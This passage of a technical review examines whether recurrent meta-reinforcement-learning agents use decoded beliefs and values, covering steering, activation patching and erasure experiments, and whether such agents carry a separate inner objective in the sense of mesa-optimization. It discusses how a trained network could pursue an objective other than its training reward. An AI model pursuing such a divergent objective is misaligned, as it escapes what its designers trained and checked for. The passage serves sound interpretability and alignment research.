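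Wang and colleagues emphasise that the learning algorithm in the activations can differ from the one that trained the weights. This does not imply that the network has a different objective, because the algorithm determines how experience changes the hidden state and the choices that follow, not which outcomes count as better.

Two networks could keep the same belief in the two-step task even if the outer loop trained one to collect rewards and the other to avoid them. After the same history, both might have a belief of 0.88 that $S_1$ is more likely to give a reward, but one would choose the action that usually leads there and the other would avoid it. They would share an inference algorithm but have opposite objectives. Networks with different algorithms can also have the same objective, since a Bayesian learner, a model-based learner and a large table of precomputed moves can all be used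 to increase the outer return.

The experiments on reward-trained agents in this section were not designed to detect an objective other than the training reward. In the volatile bandit and the two-step task, the candidate algorithms all learned about that reward. Jensen and colleagues likewise defined a good rollout by how soon it led to the rewarded goal. To detect a different objective, researchers would need candidates that learn in the same way but seek different outcomes, and a task on which they choose differently. For example, if a light had accompanied every reward during training, researchers could separate the two at test and see which one the network's choices followed.

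## Whether the policy uses what can be decoded

A policy uses a decoded quantity if changing only that quantity in the hidden state changes behaviour as the quantity's role predicts. If the quantity is the left arm's expected payoff, raising it should make the agent choose left more often without altering its estimate for the right arm. Decoding can't establish this, even with good controls. State-machine simulation is only a partial test, because it replaces the whole memory at once. Researchers can test a single quantity by steering it, swapping it between two histories or erasing it.

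### Three interventions on a bandit agent

Steering moves the hidden state along the decoder's direction. Suppose a linear decoder estimates the left arm's expected payoff as $w \cdot h + b$. The smallest change that raises this estimate by $\Delta$ is

$$h' = h + \Delta\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

The prediction covers both the size and direction of the effect. If a policy follows the softmax described earlier with $\beta = 0.05$ and has no preference between the arms on the last pull, raising the left arm's expected payoff by 0.05 should increase the probability of choosing left from 50 to 73 percent. Raising both arms' expected payoffs equally should leave the probability at 50 percent.

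Steering at the moment of choice is a weak test. The policy layer scores each action with a weighted sum of the hidden state, so steering changes the log odds of left over right by

$$\Delta\,\frac{(u_L - u_R)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

where $u_L$ and $u_R$ are the weights for the two actions. Any direction that overlaps with $u_L - u_R$ will change the choice, even if it encodes only a preference for one arm. It is more revealing to steer earlier and see whether the change combines with new evidence. Suppose the belief about the left arm is Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.5, and researchers raise the mean to 0.6 without changing the amount of evidence behind it. After one more loss, the mean should be 0.48 instead of 0.40, so most of the change should survive. In an LSTM, researchers would have to shift the cell state too, because it carries the memory forward.

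Swapping replaces all or part of the hidden state after one history with the corresponding values after another. This is often called activation patching or an interchange intervention, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms. Swapping the entire hidden state must make the agent act as it would after the other history, because nothing else in the agent stores the past. Swapping only the part that encodes the left arm's payoff is more informative. The table shows two histories from a seven-pull game, each with one pull left.

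| Hidden state | Left arm | Right arm | Best last pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target history | 3 wins, 1 loss: mean 0.67 | 1 win, 1 loss: mean 0.50 | Left |
| Source history | 1 win, 3 losses: mean 0.33 | 0 wins, 2 losses: mean 0.25 | Left |
| Target with the source's left-arm value | Mean 0.33 | Mean 0.50 | Right |

Both histories favour the left arm, but the combination favours the right, so an agent that switches to the right arm after the swap is not just copying the source's choice. If the policy uses only the belief, swapping between two histories with the same counts in a different order should change nothing.

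The quantity may be spread over many units, so researchers first look for an invertible matrix $A$ that gathers it into a few coordinates. If $D$ selects those coordinates, the new state is

$$\hat h = A^{-1}\left[(I - D)\,A\,h^{\text{target}} + D\,A\,h^{\text{source}}\right]$$

One method, distributed alignment search, trains $A$ to make the swaps produce the predicted behaviour, so its success has to be measured on pairs of histories not used in training.

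Erasing removes the differences in a quantity between histories. With a linear decoder, researchers can set $w \cdot h$ to its average value $m$ every time:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h - m}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

If the policy uses the left arm's payoff, its choices should stop depending on wins and losses on the left but still depend on those on the right. A general fall in reward would not show this, since almost any damage to the network could cause one.

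### How interventions can mislead

An intervention can put the network in a state that no real history produces. In a linked bandit, the two arms' payoff probabilities add up to 1. Raising the left arm's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 while holding the right arm's at 0.5 creates a combination the agent has never encountered, so its next choice may reveal little about how it normally works.

Swapping coordinates between two natural states can also produce an unnatural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that enough swaps will produce such states for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.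 They also found that three common intervention methods moved states away from their natural distribution in practice.

Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, but harmful if it activates normally inactive pathways, which could produce the predicted behaviour for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues also describe "dormant" changes, which affect behaviour only in circumstances the experiment doesn't test. These are a particular concern in a recurrent agent, because a change that doesn't affect the next pull could affect a later one.

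A common control is to shift the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* does this for a planning network over a range of stimulation strengths. If only shifts along the decoded direction change the choice as predicted, the change is less likely to come from general disruption. Using small shifts, or swapping activity between similar histories, also keeps the network closer to its usual states.

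A failed intervention can also be misleading, because the network may hold a second copy of the quantity or restore the original value from other units at the next step. The recovery from disturbances that Li and colleagues observed could have this effect, though recovery took much longer in two games with moving opponents or prey. After erasing a quantity, researchers should therefore fit a new decoder, preferably a nonlinear one, to check that the information is gone.

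Changing one part of a network at a time can also miss effects that depend on two parts jointly. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compared single and joint changes in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible when both parts were changed together.

The effect of ablating a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists zeros, averages, random noise and activations from another run as common choices. If a unit's activity rises with the left arm's payoff, setting it to zero may represent a low payoff rather than erase the payoff information.

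### Transplanting the memory of an adapted agent

Few researchers have steered, swapped or erased a decoded belief or value in an RL² agent, even in 2025 and 2026. Kuo and colleagues tested variants that changed the training method, which is different from removing a belief from a trained network and observing the network's choices.

In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues altered the memory of a GRU agent trained in the style of RL² on ten-by-ten mazes. The agent sees only the three-by-three area around it. It typically needed about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on a route when it started with an empty memory, but only about 50 when it was given the hidden state of an agent that had already adapted.

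They then tested which part of the hidden state mattered. They matched hidden states to the shapes of the agent's routes using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two sets of data that correlate most strongly. The agent still needed about 50 steps when they replaced everything except the best-matched directions with noise, but it needed about 250 again when they replaced only those directions. General disruption is unlikely to explain the slowdown, because the agent performed well despite noise in the rest of its hidden state.

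This shows that the agent uses information in those directions to navigate. But the directions were chosen to match routes, and the result would look the same if they encoded a belief about the maze or the value of a location. A better test would be to give the agent the memory of a different maze, since it should then head for where the goal was in that maze.

### Changing the prediction error that the policy receives

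In their sixth simulation, Wang and colleagues changed a reward prediction error in a recurrent meta-learner and observed its choices. They were modelling an experiment in which researchers blocked or triggered dopamine release in rats. The agent chooses between a safe arm that always gives a reward of 1 and a risky arm that gives 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5, so the risky arm's average reward is 0.5 or 2 per pull. Each episode begins with five forced pulls of each arm, followed by 20 free choices.

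This agent has separate LSTMs for the critic and the policy, with 48 units each. The critic receives the reward, while the policy receives the prediction error calculated from the critic's output instead of the reward. After about 67,000 training episodes, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and ran 1,333 test episodes under a control condition and three interventions.

| When the intervention applied | Change to the error | Equivalent change in reward | Effect on choices |
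|---|---|---|---|
| The risky arm paid | −4 | From 4 to 0 | Fewer risky choices |
| The agent chose the safe arm | −1 | From 1 to 0 | More risky choices |
| The risky arm did not pay | +1 | From 0 to 1 | More risky choices |

The shifts resembled those in the rats. With the weights frozen, they are clear evidence that the policy uses the prediction error it receives.

However, the policy receives the error as an input and has no other information about reward, so the agent could not have learned the task without using it. Altering the error amounts to misreporting the reward. The experiment therefore does not show that an ordinary RL² agent, which receives the reward itself, calculates an error in its hidden state or uses one. Two of the interventions also put the agent in unfamiliar situations, because in training the safe arm never gave a reward of 0 and the risky arm never gave a reward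 of 1.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dopamine might supply reward information to the prefrontal cortex in the same way. Later animal evidence does not fully support this. In the task from *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, animals used rewards to infer which option was currently better, but dopamine manipulations indicated that dopamine did not cause these belief updates.

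### Reversal learning in a network and in mice

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, trained recurrent networks and mice on the same task. On each trial, the player chooses left or right. A reward becomes available on each side with its own probability and stays there until the player collects it. The two probabilities are either 0.6 and 0.1 or 0.525 and 0.175, and they change every 60 to 80 trials without a signal.

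The five networks each had 100 ordinary recurrent units, not LSTM units, and their weights changed only between sessions of 500 trials. After training, three values could be decoded linearly from the hidden states before each choice: the difference between the two sides' values, their sum, and the value of the side chosen last. Hattori and colleagues estimated these values by fitting a reinforcement learning model to the networks' choices.

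They then silenced 30 percent of the units just before the choice on about 13 percent of trials. The networks' choices depended less on past rewards and past choices, and more on a fixed bias towards one side. But silencing these units removes everything they encode, not just value. The networks also had no other way to carry information from one trial to the next, so silencing was almost certain to weaken the influence of past trials to some extent. The experiment shows that the choices depend on the recurrent activity, but not which of the decoded signals they depend on.

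To test the role of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in slow learning across sessions, the researchers used light to block an enzyme that neurons need to strengthen their connections. They did this after every choice for 30 sessions in five mice, which learned the task more slowly than five control mice. In another five mice that had already mastered the task, the same treatment on alternate sessions had no detectable effect. Strengthening these connections therefore seems to matter for learning the strategy but not for using it from trial to trial, much as the networks need weight changes only during training.

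Recordings from seven mice contained all three value signals. The researchers decoded the change in value from the change in activity between neighbouring trials to avoid being misled by slow drift, the problem that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein identified. They then used light to inactivate the region on about 13 percent of trials in six other mice. The influence of past rewards on the next choice largely disappeared, while the same light had no significant effect in five control mice.

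The influence of past rewards largely returned on the following trials, so the mice must have kept a record of them throughout the inactivation. Each mouse relied more on its bias towards one side, but its choices did not become more random. This result is more informative than the corresponding network result because other brain regions could have guided the choice without the orbitofrontal cortex.

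Inactivation still doesn't isolate value, since it affects everything the region does. The decoding results also differed between the networks and mice. In the networks, all three signals became easier to decode during training and tracked how strongly choices depended on past rewards. In mice, this was not true of the difference between the two sides' values, the signal that should drive the choice most directly.

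*Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* describes a more targeted experiment on recurrent networks performing a reversal task. Pushing the networks' activity along or against the direction that encoded the probability of a reversal biased their choices. The experiment also included pushes in a random direction as a control. This is much closer to the steering test for a bandit agent than silencing a third of the units is.

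### Decoding and then changing a plan

The most complete example of decoding followed by intervention comes from a study of a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*). The agent has three layers of convolutional LSTM units, and its memory is laid out like the board. It learned only this game, and the whole board is visible, so it has no hidden task to infer and is not a meta-learner.

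They first fitted linear decoders to predict, for each square, whether the agent would next step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would next push a box off it and in which direction. Each decoder read only the 32 activations at that square. The decoders did far better than ones that read the board directly. Together, their predictions formed connected routes, which improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

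Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route, which the agent takes without intervention, and a long route. To make it take the long route, they added the decoder's vector for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar length. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each type.

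| Layer | Agent's route, decoder vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, decoder vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses the decoded plan, because the researchers predicted a specific and worse route, and a trial counted as a success only if the agent also completed the puzzle. Damaging its memory would not normally make it take that route and still finish. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also changed to the long route. Random vectors were less reliable but sometimes worked, and their success rates varied widely between sets. Disturbing the memory at squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid them.

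The decoded quantities are the agent's own future moves and their effects, not beliefs or values, so the result does not carry over directly to a bandit agent. Researchers could still apply the same method to one by decoding the expected payoff of each arm, changing one of these estimates partway through a task, and predicting the agent's choices over the remaining pulls.

### Beliefs and other decoded facts in language models

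Language models provide more distant evidence. Some use the information that can be decoded from them, while others apparently do not. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) repeated the experiments of Balcells and colleagues on six hidden Markov models. Steering a language model along the directions that encoded its belief about the hidden state changed its predictions, both before and after post-training.

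*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a board game played with X and O. Even before this training, a decoder could identify whose turn it was with perfect accuracy. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's activations when X was to move and when O was, then added multiples of it at six layers as the model chose its move. These additions alone did not determine the move.

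## Whether these signals show a separate inner objective

A policy can use a decoded value without having an objective of its own. The value could be an intermediate result in a fixed calculation learned during training, just as a car's speed is an input to the formula for its braking distance.

### Inner objectives and amortized policies

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that fits this definition. An inner objective is a slightly broader idea, covering any criterion represented inside the network that the network itself uses to select among actions, plans or updates to its estimates. A network can therefore have an inner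 objective without planning.

An agent with an amortized policy optimises nothing when it acts. Training has already worked out a mapping $f_\theta$ from history to action, and the agent applies it. The two possibilities are

$$a_t = f_\theta(\tau_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_t = \arg\max_{a}\, U_\theta(a, \tau_t)$$

where $U_\theta$ is a score that the network computes for each available action.

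An agent's behaviour alone cannot show whether it has a separate inner objective, because anyone can describe the agent as maximizing a score by giving the action it takes a 1 and every other action a 0. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* uses a bottle cap as an example. The cap keeps water in a bottle without running any optimization, which its designer did instead. An observer could still say that the cap's objective is to behave like a bottle cap, but this would explain nothing. The paper therefore uses a system's internal structure to decide whether it is an optimizer.

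To show a separate inner objective, an action's score has to measure something about the action's consequences, such as the reward it is likely to bring, and not just the network's tendency to take it. Every neural policy computes some score for each action, which the softmax converts into a probability. If those scores were enough, even a policy that had memorised all its moves would have an inner objective.

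### Applying the definitions to simple agents

The first agent looks up each move of a ten-pull bandit in a table, as in the earlier example. It has an amortized policy but no inner objective, because it never compares the two arms. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* says that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer.

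The second agent uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws a task at random from its belief and acts as if that task were the real one. If its belief is Beta(1, 2) for the left arm and Beta(3, 2) for the right, it draws a payoff probability from each distribution and pulls the arm with the higher draw. It therefore pulls the left arm 20 percent of the time.

Whether this agent has an inner objective depends on how it computes its choices. In the earlier case with only two possible bandits, suppose the agent believes with probability 0.75 that left is the better arm. It could store the better arm for each bandit, sample a bandit from its belief and pull the stored arm. Or it could sample a bandit the same way, recall the payoffs of both arms, compare them and pull the arm with the higher payoff. Both methods pull left 75 percent of the time, but only the second applies a criterion to the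 two arms.

The third agent has a clear inner objective, since it imagines several sequences of pulls, scores each by the reward it would bring, and follows the best. Jensen and colleagues' agent is the nearest example among recurrent meta-learners, but the researchers built in the signal for whether an imagined route succeeded, so the agent did not have to develop that criterion itself.

The difference shows in what someone would have to change to make each agent seek losses instead of wins while its record of past outcomes stays accurate.

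| Agent | What it does before each pull | Change needed to make it seek losses |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Finds the entry for its four counts | Rewrite entries throughout the table |
| Sampling, with stored arms | Draws a task and pulls the arm stored for it | Replace the stored arm for each task |
| Sampling, with a comparison | Draws a task and pulls the arm with the higher payoff | Pull the arm with the lower payoff |
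| Rollouts | Imagines several sequences and follows the best | Reverse the score |

A single change redirects the last two agents in every situation because one criterion governs all their choices. Real networks may fall between these cases. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* acknowledges that it is hard to say whether a given model is an optimizer, because the term has no general and precise definition and neural networks are difficult to interpret.

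### An argument in five premises

The case for a separate inner objective in these networks runs as follows:

1. The hidden state encodes beliefs about the task and estimates of value.
2. Reward changes these beliefs and estimates while the weights stay fixed, and the agent's choices improve.
3. This updating is a reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm has an objective.
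5. That objective can differ from the outer return.

If all five hold, a network trained to increase one quantity could be pursuing another.

The second premise is secure, since researchers have frozen the weights and watched the agents' choices improve. The first holds for several agents, though decoders can find some of the same information in untrained networks. Good behaviour doesn't establish the first premise, because a meta-trained agent that acts as if it held probabilistic beliefs about its task need not compute them internally (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022, *Beyond Bayes-optimality*). The main disagreements concern the other three premises.

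### Does adapting to reward amount to reinforcement learning?

Wang and colleagues describe the trained network as a free-standing learning system because it improves its choices from reward and learns differently from the outer loop that trained it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* cites this work and that of Duan and colleagues as the closest that research had come to producing mesa-optimizers by 2019. The idea of one optimizer inside another also has other precedents, such as the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which treats firms, evolution and multicellular life as optimization problems with several nested levels.

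In 2020, AI safety researchers debated online whether the DeepMind results were evidence that ordinary training produces inner optimizers. The main objection, drawn from the basic theory of partially observable problems, is that any good bandit policy has to depend on past rewards. Reward is just another observation for the policy, which uses it to choose an arm as a Pong agent uses the ball's position to choose a move. If training works at all, it will produce an agent that tries both arms and then favours the better one.

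This limits how much the result can tell us about the network's internal structure. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{search} \mid \text{adapts})}{P(\text{amortized} \mid \text{adapts})} = \frac{P(\text{adapts} \mid \text{search})}{P(\text{adapts} \mid \text{amortized})} \times \frac{P(\text{search})}{P(\text{amortized})}$$

If well-trained networks of both kinds nearly always adapt, the first ratio on the right is close to 1, and seeing a network adapt hardly changes the odds. Someone who doubted that training could produce adaptive networks should still revise that opinion, but that is a separate question.

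Very simple rules adapt too. Consider an agent that repeats its last choice after a win and switches after a loss. If two arms give rewards with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, this agent leaves the better arm after a quarter of its pulls there and the worse arm after three quarters. In the long run it spends three quarters of its time on the better arm and averages 0.625 rewards per pull, compared with 0.5 for random play. It needs to remember only its last action and reward, and it never compares the arms.

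The trained networks play better than this, often close to Bayes-optimally, but a fixed readout of a Bayesian learner's sufficient statistics could play as well. In 2002, Duff described computing such policies in advance and compared this to "compiling" a learning strategy that can then be "loaded" into an agent.

Part of the disagreement comes from the term "reinforcement learning", which refers both to a problem and to a family of methods. A network that earns more reward as it gains experience is solving a reinforcement learning problem, so the third premise is true in that sense. Whether the network also runs one of the familiar methods, which would mean doing something like storing a value for each action and correcting it from reward, depends on evidence about its internal updates. For the two-step task, the best match so far is Bayesian inference about which state is better, with some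 extra dependence on past inputs.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

An adaptive agent may only be working out which familiar task it faces. In the two-bandit example, it only needs to recognise which of two cases it is in, because training has already determined what to do in each. A more general learner could also acquire behaviour that no training task required. Agents can fall anywhere between these two extremes, but the difference matters because the training tasks constrain an agent that only recognises tasks much more tightly than a general learner.

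The bandit agents seem mostly to recognise tasks like those they trained on, rather than follow a general procedure for increasing reward. Agents trained on bandits with linked arms did worse on bandits with independent arms, and the simulated ant that had learned to run forwards could not learn to run backwards. An agent with a general procedure should have coped better with such changes, unless that procedure was poor.

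*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* offers a simple model of when training would favour a network that optimises for itself. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Let $P$ be the total available to the training process, $N$ the number of task instances, $x$ the amount that the trained network performs within each instance, and $f(x)$ the amount that training has to spend to find a network capable of this. Training divides whatever is left among all the instances, so the best choice of $x$ is

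$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As an invented example, let $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = 5x^2$. With 10 instances, the best $x$ is 1, and training supplies 99.5 bits per instance. With 100 instances, the best $x$ is 10, and training supplies only 5 bits per instance. More varied tasks make it more worthwhile for the network to do more of the optimization itself.

The model assumes that each instance needs a completely different policy. Two-armed bandits are far from meeting this assumption. There are infinitely many of them, but the final answer is always left or right, and similar counts usually call for the same choice. The paper notes that training need not produce a mesa-optimizer for tic-tac-toe, since simple rules solve it perfectly. A ten-pull bandit is more like tic-tac-toe than chess. A large family of mazes, each with its own route to a hidden goal, would fit the model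 better.

The paper suggests that memory favours mesa-optimizers because a network can store intermediate results and continue a calculation at the next step. But a standard RL² agent makes just one pass through its network between pulls. Ten pulls can unfold in about a million ways, far too many for a small network to examine in one pass. It could compare a score for each arm, but any long-run value in that score would have to come mostly from what the network learned in training.

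### Search and control

Defining an optimizer as a system that searches leaves out some systems that steer towards a goal. A search system compares several candidates and picks the best before acting. A controller, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, acts without testing its options first, then observes the result and corrects course.

A bandit agent looks more like a controller, since every pull is a real action that it can't undo. The agent could be applying the same feedback rule throughout, even though its improvement from early pulls to late ones may resemble a search over policies.

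A controller may still have an inner objective if some part of it represents the target separately from the rule for reaching it. A thermostat's dial is such a part. Turning it from 20 to 25 degrees makes the device heat any room to 25, without changing the rest of the mechanism. The agent that repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss has no such part. Its two rules make it tend towards the better arm without assigning a value to any outcome. To find out whether a recurrent meta-learner represents a target separately, researchers would need to look for a part of the network that they could change to redirect its behaviour across many tasks.

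The distinction between search and control matters for safety, though control isn't automatically harmless. A network that searches can work out a new plan for a situation that never occurred in training, and the plan will serve whatever objective the network has. An amortized policy has to extend its stored mapping to the new situation, and may behave incompetently there. But a network that has learned to reproduce the results of a search can act just like the searching network in familiar situations. A general enough learning rule could also produce effective new behaviour without examining alternatives in advance.

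### Does a learning algorithm have an objective?

The fourth premise is most plausible for a network that runs something like Q-learning in its activations, because the signal it treats as reward determines what its value estimates measure. The network would therefore have an inner objective of increasing that signal, even if it never planned ahead.

Bayesian inference is different, because the same belief can guide one agent towards rewards and another away from them, as in the two-step example. The preference affects only how the network turns its belief into an action. If the network uses a fixed readout for that step, the outer loop chose the readout using an objective, but the network need not represent that objective.

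The small LSTM that Ortega and colleagues trained to predict coin tosses also adapts with its weights fixed, but few people would conclude that it prefers heads. A bandit agent may update its memory in a similar way, and that update may seem more purposeful mainly because one of the inputs is called "reward". The agent's actions do favour reward, but a lookup table's actions would too.

Chen and colleagues' planning agents give some support to the fourth premise, because their scores for moves changed roughly as they would if the network compared the two branches. But training on the outer return would also produce this pattern in a good amortized policy. To show that the agent applies a criterion, researchers would have to find a separate value for each branch, change one of them, and show that the agent's preference changes accordingly.

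### Why training tasks cannot settle the question

The fifth premise holds in principle because the outer loop selects networks by what they do. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* writes the relationship as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

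The training objective $O_{\text{base}}$ is the outer return for a meta-learner, and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ is the network's own objective. $O_{\text{base}}$ depends only on the policy $\pi_\theta$, so any $O_{\text{mesa}}$ that leads to the same policy on the training tasks scores equally well.

In the paper's example, a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else can turn the lamp on. The outer loop rewards light. An agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises light will behave identically, pressing the button as often as they can, even though the timing of the reward is enough to show that it comes from the lamp.

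For a recurrent meta-learner, the most obvious inner objective is fed reward, the reward that the network receives as an input at every step. In the usual set-up, this is the same reward that the outer loop adds up. The paper describes how training can, in effect, determine in advance which easily measured quantities correlate with the true objective, and leave the network to maximise those. A network that maximised fed reward would not have to infer anything about the outer return.

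Fed reward also makes the hypothesis hard to test. If it equals the outer reward at every step, and both agents use the same discount factor, then the long-run values are equal for every history $h$ and action $a$:

$$Q_{\text{fed}}(h, a) = Q_{\text{outer}}(h, a)$$

If an inner objective and the outer return assign the same values on the tested tasks, a decoder fitted to one also fits the other. An amortized policy trained on the outer return can carry the same information without a separate inner objective, either because the information helps it choose good actions or because the critic shares its hidden state. Decoding more precisely or running the same tasks more times would not show which explanation is right.

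Misreporting the reward at test also does not show whether the agent has an inner objective of maximising the reward it is fed or only an amortized policy. If researchers report a reward after the agent pulls a losing arm, both kinds of agent should return to that arm. The amortized policy should do so because such inputs came from good arms in training. The altered prediction errors in the sixth simulation of Wang and colleagues fit both explanations for the same reason.

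### A cost the network never sees

The outer return and fed reward can come apart if the outer loop charges for something that the network's inputs don't show. Arm A pays 0.5 on average and arm B pays 0.7. The outer loop subtracts 0.3 for every pull of B, but the network receives only the original payoff. Over 100 pulls, the totals are:

| Choice | Fed reward | Outer return |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50 | 50 |
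| Always B | 70 | 40 |

A policy that is best for the outer return picks A, and a maximiser of fed reward picks B.

The cost has to be present throughout training, always on the same arm. If researchers introduce it only at test, after freezing the weights, the network gets no information about it, and every well-trained agent will pick B. Even with the cost present in training, the result needs careful interpretation, because a network's inner objective could include the cost. The network could learn to score each arm by the reward it is fed and subtract 0.3 from B.

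| When the cost applies | Amortized policy | Maximiser of fed reward | Maximiser of a learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | B | B | B |
| Only at test | B | B | B |
| Throughout training | A | B | A |

If an agent kept choosing B after long training with the cost, that would support the fed-reward hypothesis, provided that other agents could learn to choose A under the same conditions. If they could not, the training might have failed. Choosing A would rule out the simple fed-reward objective, but the agent could still have either an amortized policy or an inner objective that matched the outer return.

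To make this a meta-learning problem, the payoffs have to vary. Suppose each task draws both payoff probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, and only B carries the cost. Once an agent knows the payoffs, it should choose B only if B's payoff is at least 0.3 higher than A's. A maximiser of fed reward chooses B whenever B's payoff is higher, so the two policies choose differently on 25.5 percent of tasks. The best policy earns an outer return of about 0.557 per pull, and the fed-reward maximiser earns about 0.517. The difference is about 4 points over 100 pulls, which creates some training pressure to remove a fed-reward objective if one had formed early.

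The hidden state of a successful agent might well contain two values for B. The agent needs an estimate of the visible payoff, 0.7 in the first example, to recognise its task. Its critic needs 0.4, because the outer loop trains it on returns after the cost. Decoding 0.7 would therefore not show that the agent was pursuing fed reward, and decoding 0.4 would not show that the policy used the critic's prediction.

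Researchers would learn more by changing the activations, but this might not settle the matter. On the last pull, a softmax policy with $\beta = 0.05$ could handle the cost by adding a constant 6 (0.3 divided by 0.05) to its log odds for A over B. If researchers removed this constant, the agent would choose like a maximiser of fed reward. It would still be debatable whether the constant represents a cost or is only a fixed bias towards A. The cost interpretation would be more convincing if the same quantity also changed the agent's exploration decisions by the right amount when many pulls remained.

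### How training shapes the attitude to risk

An agent can also appear to have a different objective because it trained under different conditions. Grau-Moya and colleagues meta-trained LSTM agents to choose between two urns of ten marbles. The marble drawn from the chosen urn gives a reward of 1 if it is green, −1 if red and 0 if white. One urn always holds marbles of a single colour, so its payoff is certain, and the other usually holds a mixture.

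In ordinary training, an agent learns to prefer the urn with the higher average payoff, however much the payoffs vary. Grau-Moya and colleagues left the rewards as they were but changed how often each outcome occurred. If $T(o \mid a)$ is the normal probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$, and $V(o)$ is the agent's current estimate of how good that outcome is, the altered probability is

$$\rho(o \mid a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, T(o \mid a)\, e^{\beta V(o)}$$

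where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the entropy weight above.) A positive $\beta$ makes the environment kinder than it should be, and a negative $\beta$ makes it harsher. In practice they drew several possible outcomes and picked among them with a softmax over their estimated values, which approximates the formula.

Take an urn with five green and five red marbles, and assume that $V$ equals the marble's reward. The true average payoff is 0. With $\beta = -1$, the probability of a green marble during training falls from 0.5 to 0.12, and the average payoff falls to −0.76. An urn that contains only green and red marbles then needs at least nine green ones to be better than a certain payoff of 0. An urn with ten identical marbles is unaffected, because only one outcome is possible. For small $\beta$, the agent's value for an action is approximately

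$$\hat Q(a) \approx \mathbb{E}[V(o)] + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}[V(o)]$$

so a negative $\beta$ acts like a penalty on variable payoffs.

They trained five agents for each value of $\beta$. At test, the certain urn held only white marbles, and the other held each of the 66 possible mixtures of green, red and white in turn. Outcomes now had their normal probabilities. Agents trained with $\beta = -1$ still chose the certain urn most of the time, and agents became more willing to take risks as $\beta$ rose. With $\beta = 0$ they were close to risk-neutral. The same pattern appeared when the agents had to discover the urns' contents over 20 draws.

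The cautious agents turned down urns with a positive average payoff because they had learned a policy suited to a harsher environment and kept using it in a normal one. The outer return is an average over what happens in training, so changing the training outcomes changes which policy has the highest outer return. An observer who saw only the tests might conclude that the agents had acquired an objective of their own. A gap between an agent's choices and the best choices at test is therefore weak evidence for a separate inner objective.

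In a further experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues first trained 20 agents on urns without blue or yellow marbles. They then trained a top-level agent that received the average and the spread of the 20 agents' value estimates. The spread is larger when something is unfamiliar. The top-level agent's training included blue marbles, which the 20 agents had never seen. If the blue marbles carried a negative reward, the top-level agent later avoided urns with yellow marbles, which were new to all of the agents. If the reward was positive, it favoured those urns. Its apparent general preference for or against novelty came from the reward for one colour in training.

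The urn results are compatible with both an amortized policy and an inner objective. A cautious agent might have stored a set of cautious choices, or it might compute a value for each urn and compare them. If it computes values, it could be cautious because it expects too many red marbles, or because it predicts the draws correctly and penalises variation. Either could produce a value of −0.76 for the urn with five green and five red marbles, so decoding that value would not distinguish them. Researchers would have to find the estimate of the chance of a green marble that the policy actually uses, and set it to 50 percent. If the agent was cautious because its estimate was only 12 percent, it should become indifferent between this urn and a certain payoff of 0. An agent that penalised variation would already have an estimate of 50 percent and would still choose the certain payoff.
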